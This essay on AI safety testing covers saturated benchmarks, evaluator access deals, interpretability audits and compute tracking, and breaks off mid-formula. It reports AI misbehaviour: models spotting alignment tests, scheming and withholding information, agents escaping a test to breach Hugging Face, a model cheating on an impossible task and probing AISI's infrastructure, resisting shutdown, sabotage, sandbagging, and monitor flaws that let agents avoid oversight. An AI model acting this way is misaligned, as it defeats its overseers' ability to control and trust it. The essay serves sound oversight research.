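A test stops distinguishing between strong models once they all pass it. One example is the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When the tier came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

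AISI's simulated computer networks have lost their usefulness as tests even faster. A model has to complete 32 steps to take over one of them, a small, weakly defended company network called The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026, and AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that an OpenAI model then became the second. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also beat a simulated industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

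By December, AISI had no harder network left that models had not beaten. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that they could do the same to a well-guarded company. Still, only about eight months had passed since a model first beat the small network.

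AISI also estimates how long a hacking task models can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it thought that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the trend holds, a simple formula gives the life of a new suite. Suppose its longest task is *k* times as long as the longest that current models can manage, and that the manageable length doubles every *d* months. The suite will last about

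*d* × log₂ *k* months.

A suite with tasks up to sixteen times as long as current models can complete would last 32 months at the older rate of progress and about 19 months at the newer one. Doubling the length of the longest task would probably at least double the cost of writing it, and would add less than five months at the newer rate.

Testers can still include challenges that are too hard for current models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the highest level, so those challenges can still reveal further progress.

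Saturated tests still have some uses. AISI has used The Last Ones to measure how far models that anyone can download lag behind the leading models. But a saturated test can no longer show that a new model lacks a dangerous ability, which is what a developer most needs to know before releasing it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence.

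The people who built these tests can build harder ones and apply what they learned about cheating and elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability) to the next model. A funder should therefore treat tests as a running cost and the team as the lasting investment. Access to models also keeps its value as they improve, but only while the developer grants it. Two of the agreements OpenAI made with outside assessors in November 2026 were for six weeks and four months.

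### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. This mainly affects tests of what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. Training reduced the rate from 13% to 0.4% in the model o3. But the researchers warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results, in which case some of the improvement occurred only because the model suspected it was being tested.

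AISI reported a much more extreme example in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure doesn't show that the model acted on this suspicion or would have behaved worse elsewhere, but it leaves testers very few cases in which they can be confident that the suspicion made no difference.

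Some illustrative numbers show how much a pass could lose in value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system would seize power if it could, that a harmless system always passes the test, and that a harmful one passes with probability *m*. After a pass, the chance that the system is harmful is

0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9).

If a system has a 10% chance of being harmful and the test catches nine in ten harmful systems, a pass reduces that chance to about 1%. If harmful systems usually recognise the test and nine in ten get through, a pass reduces it only to about 9%. A failed test would remain strong evidence of harm in either case, so systems' suspicion that they are being tested weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure.

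Under the many-try view, developers can tolerate some false reassurance from tests. If a model behaves worse in use than it did in a test, they can correct it, and testers learn how far to trust that kind of test. Many of the faults testers look for, such as the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, are also present whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

On a critical try, nobody can compare the test results with what happened and then try again. The system that people most need to catch also has the strongest reason to behave well until it can win, which was Yudkowsky's point about lending someone ten dollars. More realistic tests help only up to a point, because no tester can safely give a system a real opportunity to take over.

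Testers have some ways around a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They can search records of what models did during training or everyday work inside the company, where there may have been no test to suspect, or use audits that examine a model's internal activity. Most of this requires the developer's records, which outsiders who can only send questions to a finished model will not have.

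### When a test causes the failure

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 began during a test, in an environment that OpenAI's technical report describes as secure. It reached part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the live systems that run its service.

Hugging Face at first knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's report lists two related episodes before the intrusion. In May, agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July, agents caused an outage.

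OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and asked the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside assessors had little time, with three researchers on site for two days at first and six in total. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A standing team that already knew OpenAI's systems could probably have started faster, which is the usual argument for paying for emergency capacity before an emergency.

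Government testers at AISI once set a model a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. This set off a security alert. AISI found no damage or leak, and in October 2026 it described the changes it had made to secure its tests and the work still to do.

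Tests of dangerous abilities are risky because, to find out the worst a model can do, testers often remove its safeguards, choose the most capable version, and give it goals that require persistence and inventiveness. Under the many-try view, an escape is a damaging accident that developers can learn from, but under the one-try view, the test could itself be the critical try, since it may be the first time anyone runs a sufficiently capable system with so few restraints.

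A laboratory with poor isolation could do more harm than good, and would then fail the no-regret test under the one-try view. Better isolation reduces the danger under both views, so a funder should pay for it before paying for harder tests. Yudkowsky would add that isolation cannot be relied on for a system much smarter than its testers. If he is right, the facility should not test systems above some level of capability.

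### Access agreements and rights to publish

Outside evaluators can examine an unreleased model only on terms its developer accepts. For METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a version without the usual restrictions and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

METR and Redwood got more access to OpenAI that summer, when they reviewed the system it uses to monitor its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

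After the Hugging Face incident, both leading American developers promised evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic gave it to six METR staff in October. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. METR has the highest of three levels of access. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

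The arrangements OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models' internal activity during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

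| Arrangement in 2026 | People and time | What they can examine | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | One researcher from each, for three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Only a broad summary of a 61-page report; they could not disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Much of what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but has no veto; METR may say whether it thinks they were justified |
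| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks | Selected models, and OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

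Critics say that OpenAI has not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments' scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that employees are useful because they tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. In the same story, OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

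Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule may matter more than the list of names. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule is tolerable for a security flaw, which an evaluator can demonstrate, but it could suppress an employee's warning about a decision that left no other evidence.

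Good terms don't make up for a lack of staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, though he would still rather have them there. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners and a process refined over decades.

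### METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026

An earlier METR study at Anthropic, finished in the autumn, is the best evidence so far of what deep access can provide. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. They examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models.

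METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. These estimates required scores for unreleased models and information about how the company's staff worked, which testing a released model could not have provided.

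Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR exercised its right to disclose this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that, because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. The evidence was also open to several interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion.

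Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He also acknowledged that the company had a commercial interest in secrecy. Someone who holds the one-try view has reason to take his argument seriously, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare for a critical try. Under the many-try view, secrecy looks more harmful, because outsiders who cannot see the evidence cannot correct the developer's mistakes.

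Access still revealed something missing from Anthropic's published account. In August, the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version of the same report and acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

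### Design choices that make testing lean

The timing of a facility's tests strongly affects which view it serves. Testing just before release suits people who expect most harm to come from customers' use, but it would have come too late for the Hugging Face intrusion, which mostly involved an unreleased model. Someone preparing for a critical try wants tests during training and before the developer's own staff put a model to work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes something closer to this, an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. METR did not have to wait for a launch, though a developer could still build a more dangerous model between reviews.

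Managers also have to divide their staff's time between two kinds of work. Designing tests that no current model can pass gives earlier warning of a dangerous new ability, which is most valuable under the one-try view. Searching products for security flaws and repeating old tests to see whether a safeguard has improved are useful mainly under the many-try view. A facility funded by customers or product teams will tend to shift towards the second kind of work, because it produces results they can use immediately.

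Publication rules can also favor one assumption about whether failures are recoverable. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors give the company time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a software flaw that criminals could exploit, but much less so if the finding is that the developer is about to run a system it cannot control. An agreement could allow the delay for ordinary flaws and require evaluators to tell a public authority immediately about evidence of a possible loss of control. This would make the facility more useful when a failure could be unrecoverable, with little effect on its everyday work.

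Test results must also be able to change a developer's decisions. A developer can commit in advance to withholding a model that reaches a certain score, or that its evaluators can no longer test reliably. Without such a commitment, the facility mostly provides information for later repairs, which is more useful if failures are recoverable. The developer may also treat a passed test as a reason to continue.

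## Tools that read a model's internal workings, for audits and monitoring

A model that passes every behavioural test may still be unsafe if it recognised the tests, so auditors would like to check what it is computing as well as what it does. A language model processes a prompt by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through its layers. Anyone running the model can record the activations, but their meaning isn't obvious, so interpretability tools try to translate them. Probes look for one thing that researchers chose in advance. Other tools split the activations into learned features without any such target, and people then work out what the features mean.

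### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one for deception, researchers collect examples of the model deceiving and being honest, record the activations in each case, and find the direction that best separates the two groups. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with a toy AI of three neurons. Averaged over many texts about cats, its activations might be (0.8, 0, 0.35), which gives a "cat direction". If *w* is that direction and *v* is a new activation, the probe's score is

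*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃.

An activation of (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.62, while (0, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.07. The probe raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but calculating the score still takes very little computation compared with running the model.

A probe can only be as good as its examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

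Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests fell to 0%, largely because the model recognised them as tests. When Anthropic subtracted a direction for that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder, the best-known tool for learning features, treats each activation as a sum of a few parts:

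*v* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is the direction of one feature and each *z* is the strength of that feature at that moment. Training favours sums close to the real activation and penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the *z*s are zero at any time. Researchers, or another AI, then read the passages where each feature is strongest and label the feature accordingly.

This can reveal things that nobody thought to look for, but the labels are often unreliable. Hopes were high after early successes in 2023. But by 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, teams mapping the same model were getting different features, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text.

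*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a way to narrow the search. The method subtracts from a model's activations everything that a catalogue of features from other models can account for, then trains a new autoencoder on what is left. The researchers planted odd objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand, in models from two families, and the feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs. However, they ranked the features by comparing text that displayed the objective with text that didn't, and an auditor who suspected nothing would not know what to compare.

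Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a successor that produces sentences instead of lists of features. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. Anthropic has used the tool in pre-release audits, and it helped find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages. But the descriptions sometimes include invented details. An invented motive is harder to check than an invented quotation, which can be compared with the text, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

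### Auditing a model and watching it in service

An audit before release can use slow tools, because investigators choose which passages to read and can follow up a suspicion for days. A monitor has to check a deployed model's behaviour in time for somebody to stop it. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, then trigger automatic safeguards or human review.

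Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes the hope for this kind of monitoring as a near-perfect brain scan that runs constantly on every deployed model, and adds that the field is very far from it. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of word fragments for each activation it reads, which Anthropic considers impractical for long transcripts or large-scale monitoring. Probes require little enough computation for these uses.

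False alarms are another obstacle. Suppose a model takes a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and a probe catches nine of those but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Staff will get about 1,009 alarms a day, and nine will be real. If the probe halts the model automatically, it will interrupt harmless work about a thousand times a day. A developer can raise the probe's threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions, or use the probe only to choose which actions a slower and more careful monitor should examine. False alarms are less of a problem for an auditor with an equally error-prone tool, because a false lead wastes only an afternoon.

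### Experiments with planted faults

Nobody knows which real models have hidden goals, so researchers test audits by training a hidden goal into a model. Sam Marks led the experiment that later ones followed, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). He and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to do whatever the scoring systems used in training would reward, even where those systems were wrong. They did this partly by training it on invented documents that described the scoring systems' errors, and then trained it not to admit its objective. The objective showed up as dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe.

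Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that could examine its internals and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. This is good evidence that deeper access helps auditors, but it does not show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

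Later replays of the game partly separate the two. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replaced the human teams. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, often because it fixed on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability and searching the training data were both key to winning. When Anthropic withheld the training data in 2026, auditors with a natural language autoencoder still won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools. The autoencoder therefore revealed something the other tools had missed, but auditors relying on it still failed at least 85% of the time.

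A single planted objective may happen to suit a particular tool, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests tools on 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and inventing citations. It is the most systematic test of auditing tools so far. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, through documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

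Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second AI to write many varied prompts, such as asking the model to continue a piece of raw text, without looking inside the model. The best of them succeeded in 58% of runs. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped only on the easiest models.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of adding an internals tool to chat |
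|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

A tool can make an investigating agent perform worse by giving it false leads. For example, steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have. Tools also found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. In a model trained to cheat on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model available now, and a better agent might have succeeded with the same evidence.

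The tools sometimes helped. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On an easy version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. With two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs each.

### Faults that nobody planted

Training a model to have one strange habit may leave unusually clear traces, so tools that find planted faults may not work as well on faults that arise by accident. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this by looking for unexpected behaviour across tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and changing the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and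 "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

The researchers then asked an AI to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three tools improved predictions for either of the two main models studied, whichever of three families the predictor came from. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. When the change did affect the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output contained such a link only 0.6% of the time.

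That is a serious warning about transfer, although predicting the effect of a reworded prompt is a different task from finding a hidden goal. The two models were also fairly small, and the transcript already gave the predictors a lot of information. The case of Claude Opus 4.6 answering in the wrong language shows that the tools can sometimes help with accidental faults, but it is a single case, compared with the thousands Karvonen's team had.

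Auditors can also catch some dangerous models without looking at their internals. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a human auditor, Sam Bowman, had two hours to judge the results. He identified all five models correctly. The agent's own reports exposed only one saboteur, because its summaries buried the clearest evidence among thousands of merely odd conversations. But the saboteurs had not learned to hide from an audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors could not reliably tell which models were concealing their abilities.

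### Catching an irrecoverable failure while it is still ordinary

The best argument for these tools is that they could turn an irrecoverable failure into a recoverable one. A hidden aim that would lead a powerful AI to seize control can still be dealt with while the model is in the laboratory, because the developer can delete the model, or retrain it and check again. If a level of capability carries a risk *q* of irrecoverable catastrophe, and audits catch a share *c* of the dangerous systems in time, the risk falls to *q*(1 − *c*), provided the developer acts on the findings. Catching half of them would halve the risk, as the preparation did at each level in the earlier ten-level example.

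The argument assumes that methods checked on today's models will still work on much stronger ones. Researchers can now test whether a tool finds faults they have planted in a model, but they cannot run that test on a superintelligence. This is a narrower form of the general dispute over learning from weaker systems, and at least some evidence bears on this narrower question.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, whom Zvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata found that most neurons in large language models have one central concept each. Much of the field, including Cammarata, had believed otherwise. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron directions he examined had one main function, and he reports that he can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If larger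 models are easier to read, growth in size is no reason to expect the tools to fail. Zvi calls the work an important update but rejects the conclusion that interpretability will soon be solved. Researchers could also know what each neuron responds to without knowing what a plan made of millions of neurons would do.

However, Google DeepMind reports that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models acting as agents through long chains of reasoning. In *AuditBench*, changing the training method was enough to cancel a tool's benefit, so a much larger change in the model could easily do the same.

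Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose an interpretability programme costs 1 unit and is worth 2 under the many-try view. Under the one-try view it is worth 20 if its methods still work at the critical try and nothing if they don't. It passes the no-regret test as long as the chance of transfer is above 5%. To beat splitting the money between the two specialist projects in the earlier example, which were worth 10 and 6, it has to satisfy

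20*t*/10 + 2/6 > 1,

where *t* is the chance of transfer. That requires *t* to be above one third. Two funders who agree about everything else could reasonably come down on opposite sides of that figure.

### Detect, correct, retry

Bowman's 2025 Anthropic essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a general plan based on early detection. Developers would train a model as well as they could and audit it several times during training, using many different methods. If they found a warning sign, they would look for its cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change something and try again. Once the warning signs stopped, they would release the model and keep monitoring it as a second line of defence. If the same problem kept coming back, they would change plans.

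Bowman claims that if an early human-level system were misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal the misalignment before the harm occurred. He doesn't claim that anyone will understand alignment well enough to predict whether a given attempt will succeed. He wrote that there had been essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is reassuring about the models of the time, but he could not have counted a fault that had escaped every test and not yet done any harm.

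An obvious objection is that retraining until a model passes selects for models that pass, whether or not they are safe. The formula from the section on testing shows when this is a problem. Put *r*, the chance that an attempt at training produces a dangerously misaligned model, in place of the 10% used there, and let *m* again be the chance that such a model passes. If the developer retries until a model passes, the chance that the final one is misaligned is

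*rm* / (*rm* + 1 − *r*).

The formula does not include the number of attempts. With *r* at 50% and *m* at 10%, the chance that the final model is misaligned is about 9%, whether the first attempt passed or the tenth. So retrying is harmless if *r* and *m* stay the same, but they might not. Retraining may remove the sign that the audit detects and leave the fault, which raises *m*. If *m* rises to 50%, the chance of misalignment is 33%. A string of failed audits is also evidence that the training method is worse than the developer thought. If *r* is really 90%, the chance is 47% even with *m* still at 10%.

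Bowman accepts the objection but says its force depends on how good and how varied the audits are. A developer with excellent versions of all the methods he lists might repeat the loop thousands of times without doing the methods much damage, while one with only two or three methods might get unlucky after a few rounds. His plan also calls for fixing the cause of a warning sign instead of hiding the sign, which is sometimes as simple as redesigning a badly scored training task.

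Using a variety of audits helps a great deal if they fail independently. Six audits that each miss half of all misaligned models would together miss 1 in 64, and with *r* at 50% the final risk would be about 1.5%. If all six missed the same half, the final risk would be 33%. Sheshadri and colleagues' results suggest that failures will often coincide. On their hardest models, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. One change in training had weakened nearly every method at once. Developers could protect at least one audit method by never using its results to adjust training, though they would then have to decide what to do when a model failed only that audit.

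Bowman also acknowledges that once systems reason much better than people, existing methods may no longer align them, and a system might get past the audits in ways no human tester had imagined. He hopes that by then trustworthy human-level systems will be doing much of the safety research. Someone with the one-try view would expect the critical try to involve systems beyond human level, and would value the plan mainly for how it might help people prepare.

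### What researchers now expect of interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced at the end of 2025 that, disappointed by its own and others' progress, it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how a neural network works. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable version of it in current models and tries the simplest methods first. It cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which it still considers useful for discovering the unexpected but not useful enough to justify the field's investment. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the best method used a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

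Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's written reasoning instead of its internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down in an experiment, researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing its task took priority. After they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, puts less weight on measurable tasks. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team starts with a puzzling behaviour, tries every tool until they understand it, and uses an objective task mainly as a final check.

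A critic in the discussion below the announcement complained that much of the safety field no longer aspires to solve misalignment, and saw the new approach as another step in that direction. He argued that fundamental discoveries seldom come from people who demand practical results within ten years. Others replied that most progress is incremental and that small improvements can add up to a large reduction in risk. Their disagreement quite closely matches the one over whether failures are recoverable, since incremental gains matter most to people who expect further chances to improve.

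*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that visible reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, is becoming less reliable for oversight. This trend also makes practical tools for reading internals more necessary.

### Which view each use favours

Audits of a model's internals are worth more if the one-try view is right. Prompting finds many ordinary faults at least as well, and customers will run into some of the rest while there is still time to fix them. Reading internals is most valuable for a fault that doesn't show in behaviour until it is too late to correct. But this advantage is only as strong as the case for transfer, which funders can test by paying for trials on accidental faults and on models trained hard to conceal something. Repeating the trials with each new generation of models would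 show how fast a method becomes less effective. An audit team that mainly looks for the causes of strange answers will be more popular with product managers, but its work will be worth more if failures are recoverable.

Monitoring with probes is somewhat more valuable if failures are recoverable. A probe learns from examples of misbehaviour that people already know about, and a person needs time to investigate most of its alarms. Each confirmed alarm also supplies another example for training the next probe, which helps only if the failure was recoverable. The difference is smaller when a developer runs probes on its unreleased models and an alarm automatically suspends the model's access to other systems until someone has investigated. This could stop a dangerous action before it was complete, but false alarms would often interrupt the developer's own research.

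## Tracking and limiting computing power

Auditors can examine a model's internals only if its developer gives them access. To monitor a developer that refuses, or one it doesn't know about, a government needs something it can observe from outside, usually computing power, or compute. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and, unlike software, cannot be copied. Very few factories can make these chips, and according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones.

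Proposals for compute governance often combine three activities. Tracking means knowing where chips are and who uses them. Verification means checking claims about what the chips are used for. Restriction means denying people chips or limiting what they may train. A country could track every chip without limiting anyone's use of it, so a funder should value each activity separately.

### Tracking the chips

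The simplest tool is a record of chip sales. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed in August 2026 that chipmakers track their customers and that the US Commerce Department turn this information into a registry. But a sales record goes out of date when the buyer resells the chips or rents them out.

Location checks limit how far a chip can be from a known place. Each chip holds a secret digital key. A server at the known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with the key and returns it. If the reply takes *t* seconds and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip is at most *vt*/2 from the server. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 km a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km, which is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look further away. But a smuggler who extracted the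 key could have a device in Singapore answer for a chip in Shanghai. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the Institute for Progress wants Congress to pass, would require location checks.

Neither method finds chips made or smuggled without a record. Large data centres are hard to hide from above, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how satellite images can supplement the patchy public information about them. An image can show that a building has gone up, but not what its computers are doing. For hidden sites, the Institute for Progress would also rely on spies and intercepted communications, much as intelligence agencies track material for nuclear weapons.

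If failures are recoverable, tracking helps people trace incidents and enforce the law. While Hugging Face was still trying to identify its attacker, records of who was renting large numbers of chips could have shortened the list of suspects. The records wouldn't have been conclusive, because running a few agents takes far fewer chips than training a model. Under the one-try view, tracking shows who could make a critical try. It can't stop anyone by itself, but it could help enforce a halt, which might achieve nothing if it missed one large cluster. Tracking costs little compared with the size of the industry it covers and is useful in both cases, so it passes the no-regret test about as easily as any AI policy.

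### Verifying what the chips are doing

If two rival countries agree not to train models above a certain size, each must convince the other that its declared work follows the rules, that its known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no secret data centres. Equipment inside a data centre can help with the first two, but the third depends on tracking.

The Institute for Progress describes four ways to check how computing power is used. Meters can record a data centre's power use and other rough signals, from which inspectors infer what kind of work is running. Security features built into chips can produce signed statements about how the chips are used. Spot checks repeat a small part of the declared work to see whether the results match. An AI system that both sides trust could read one side's confidential records, report only whether it found a breach, and then have its memory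 wiped.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* explains how spot checks might work in practice. A device called a network tap copies the traffic between servers. The operator commits to the records in advance, typically by handing over a short digital fingerprint of each, so that any later change would show. The verifier picks records at random and examines them on computers cut off from the outside world, so the secrets in them do not leak. If a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

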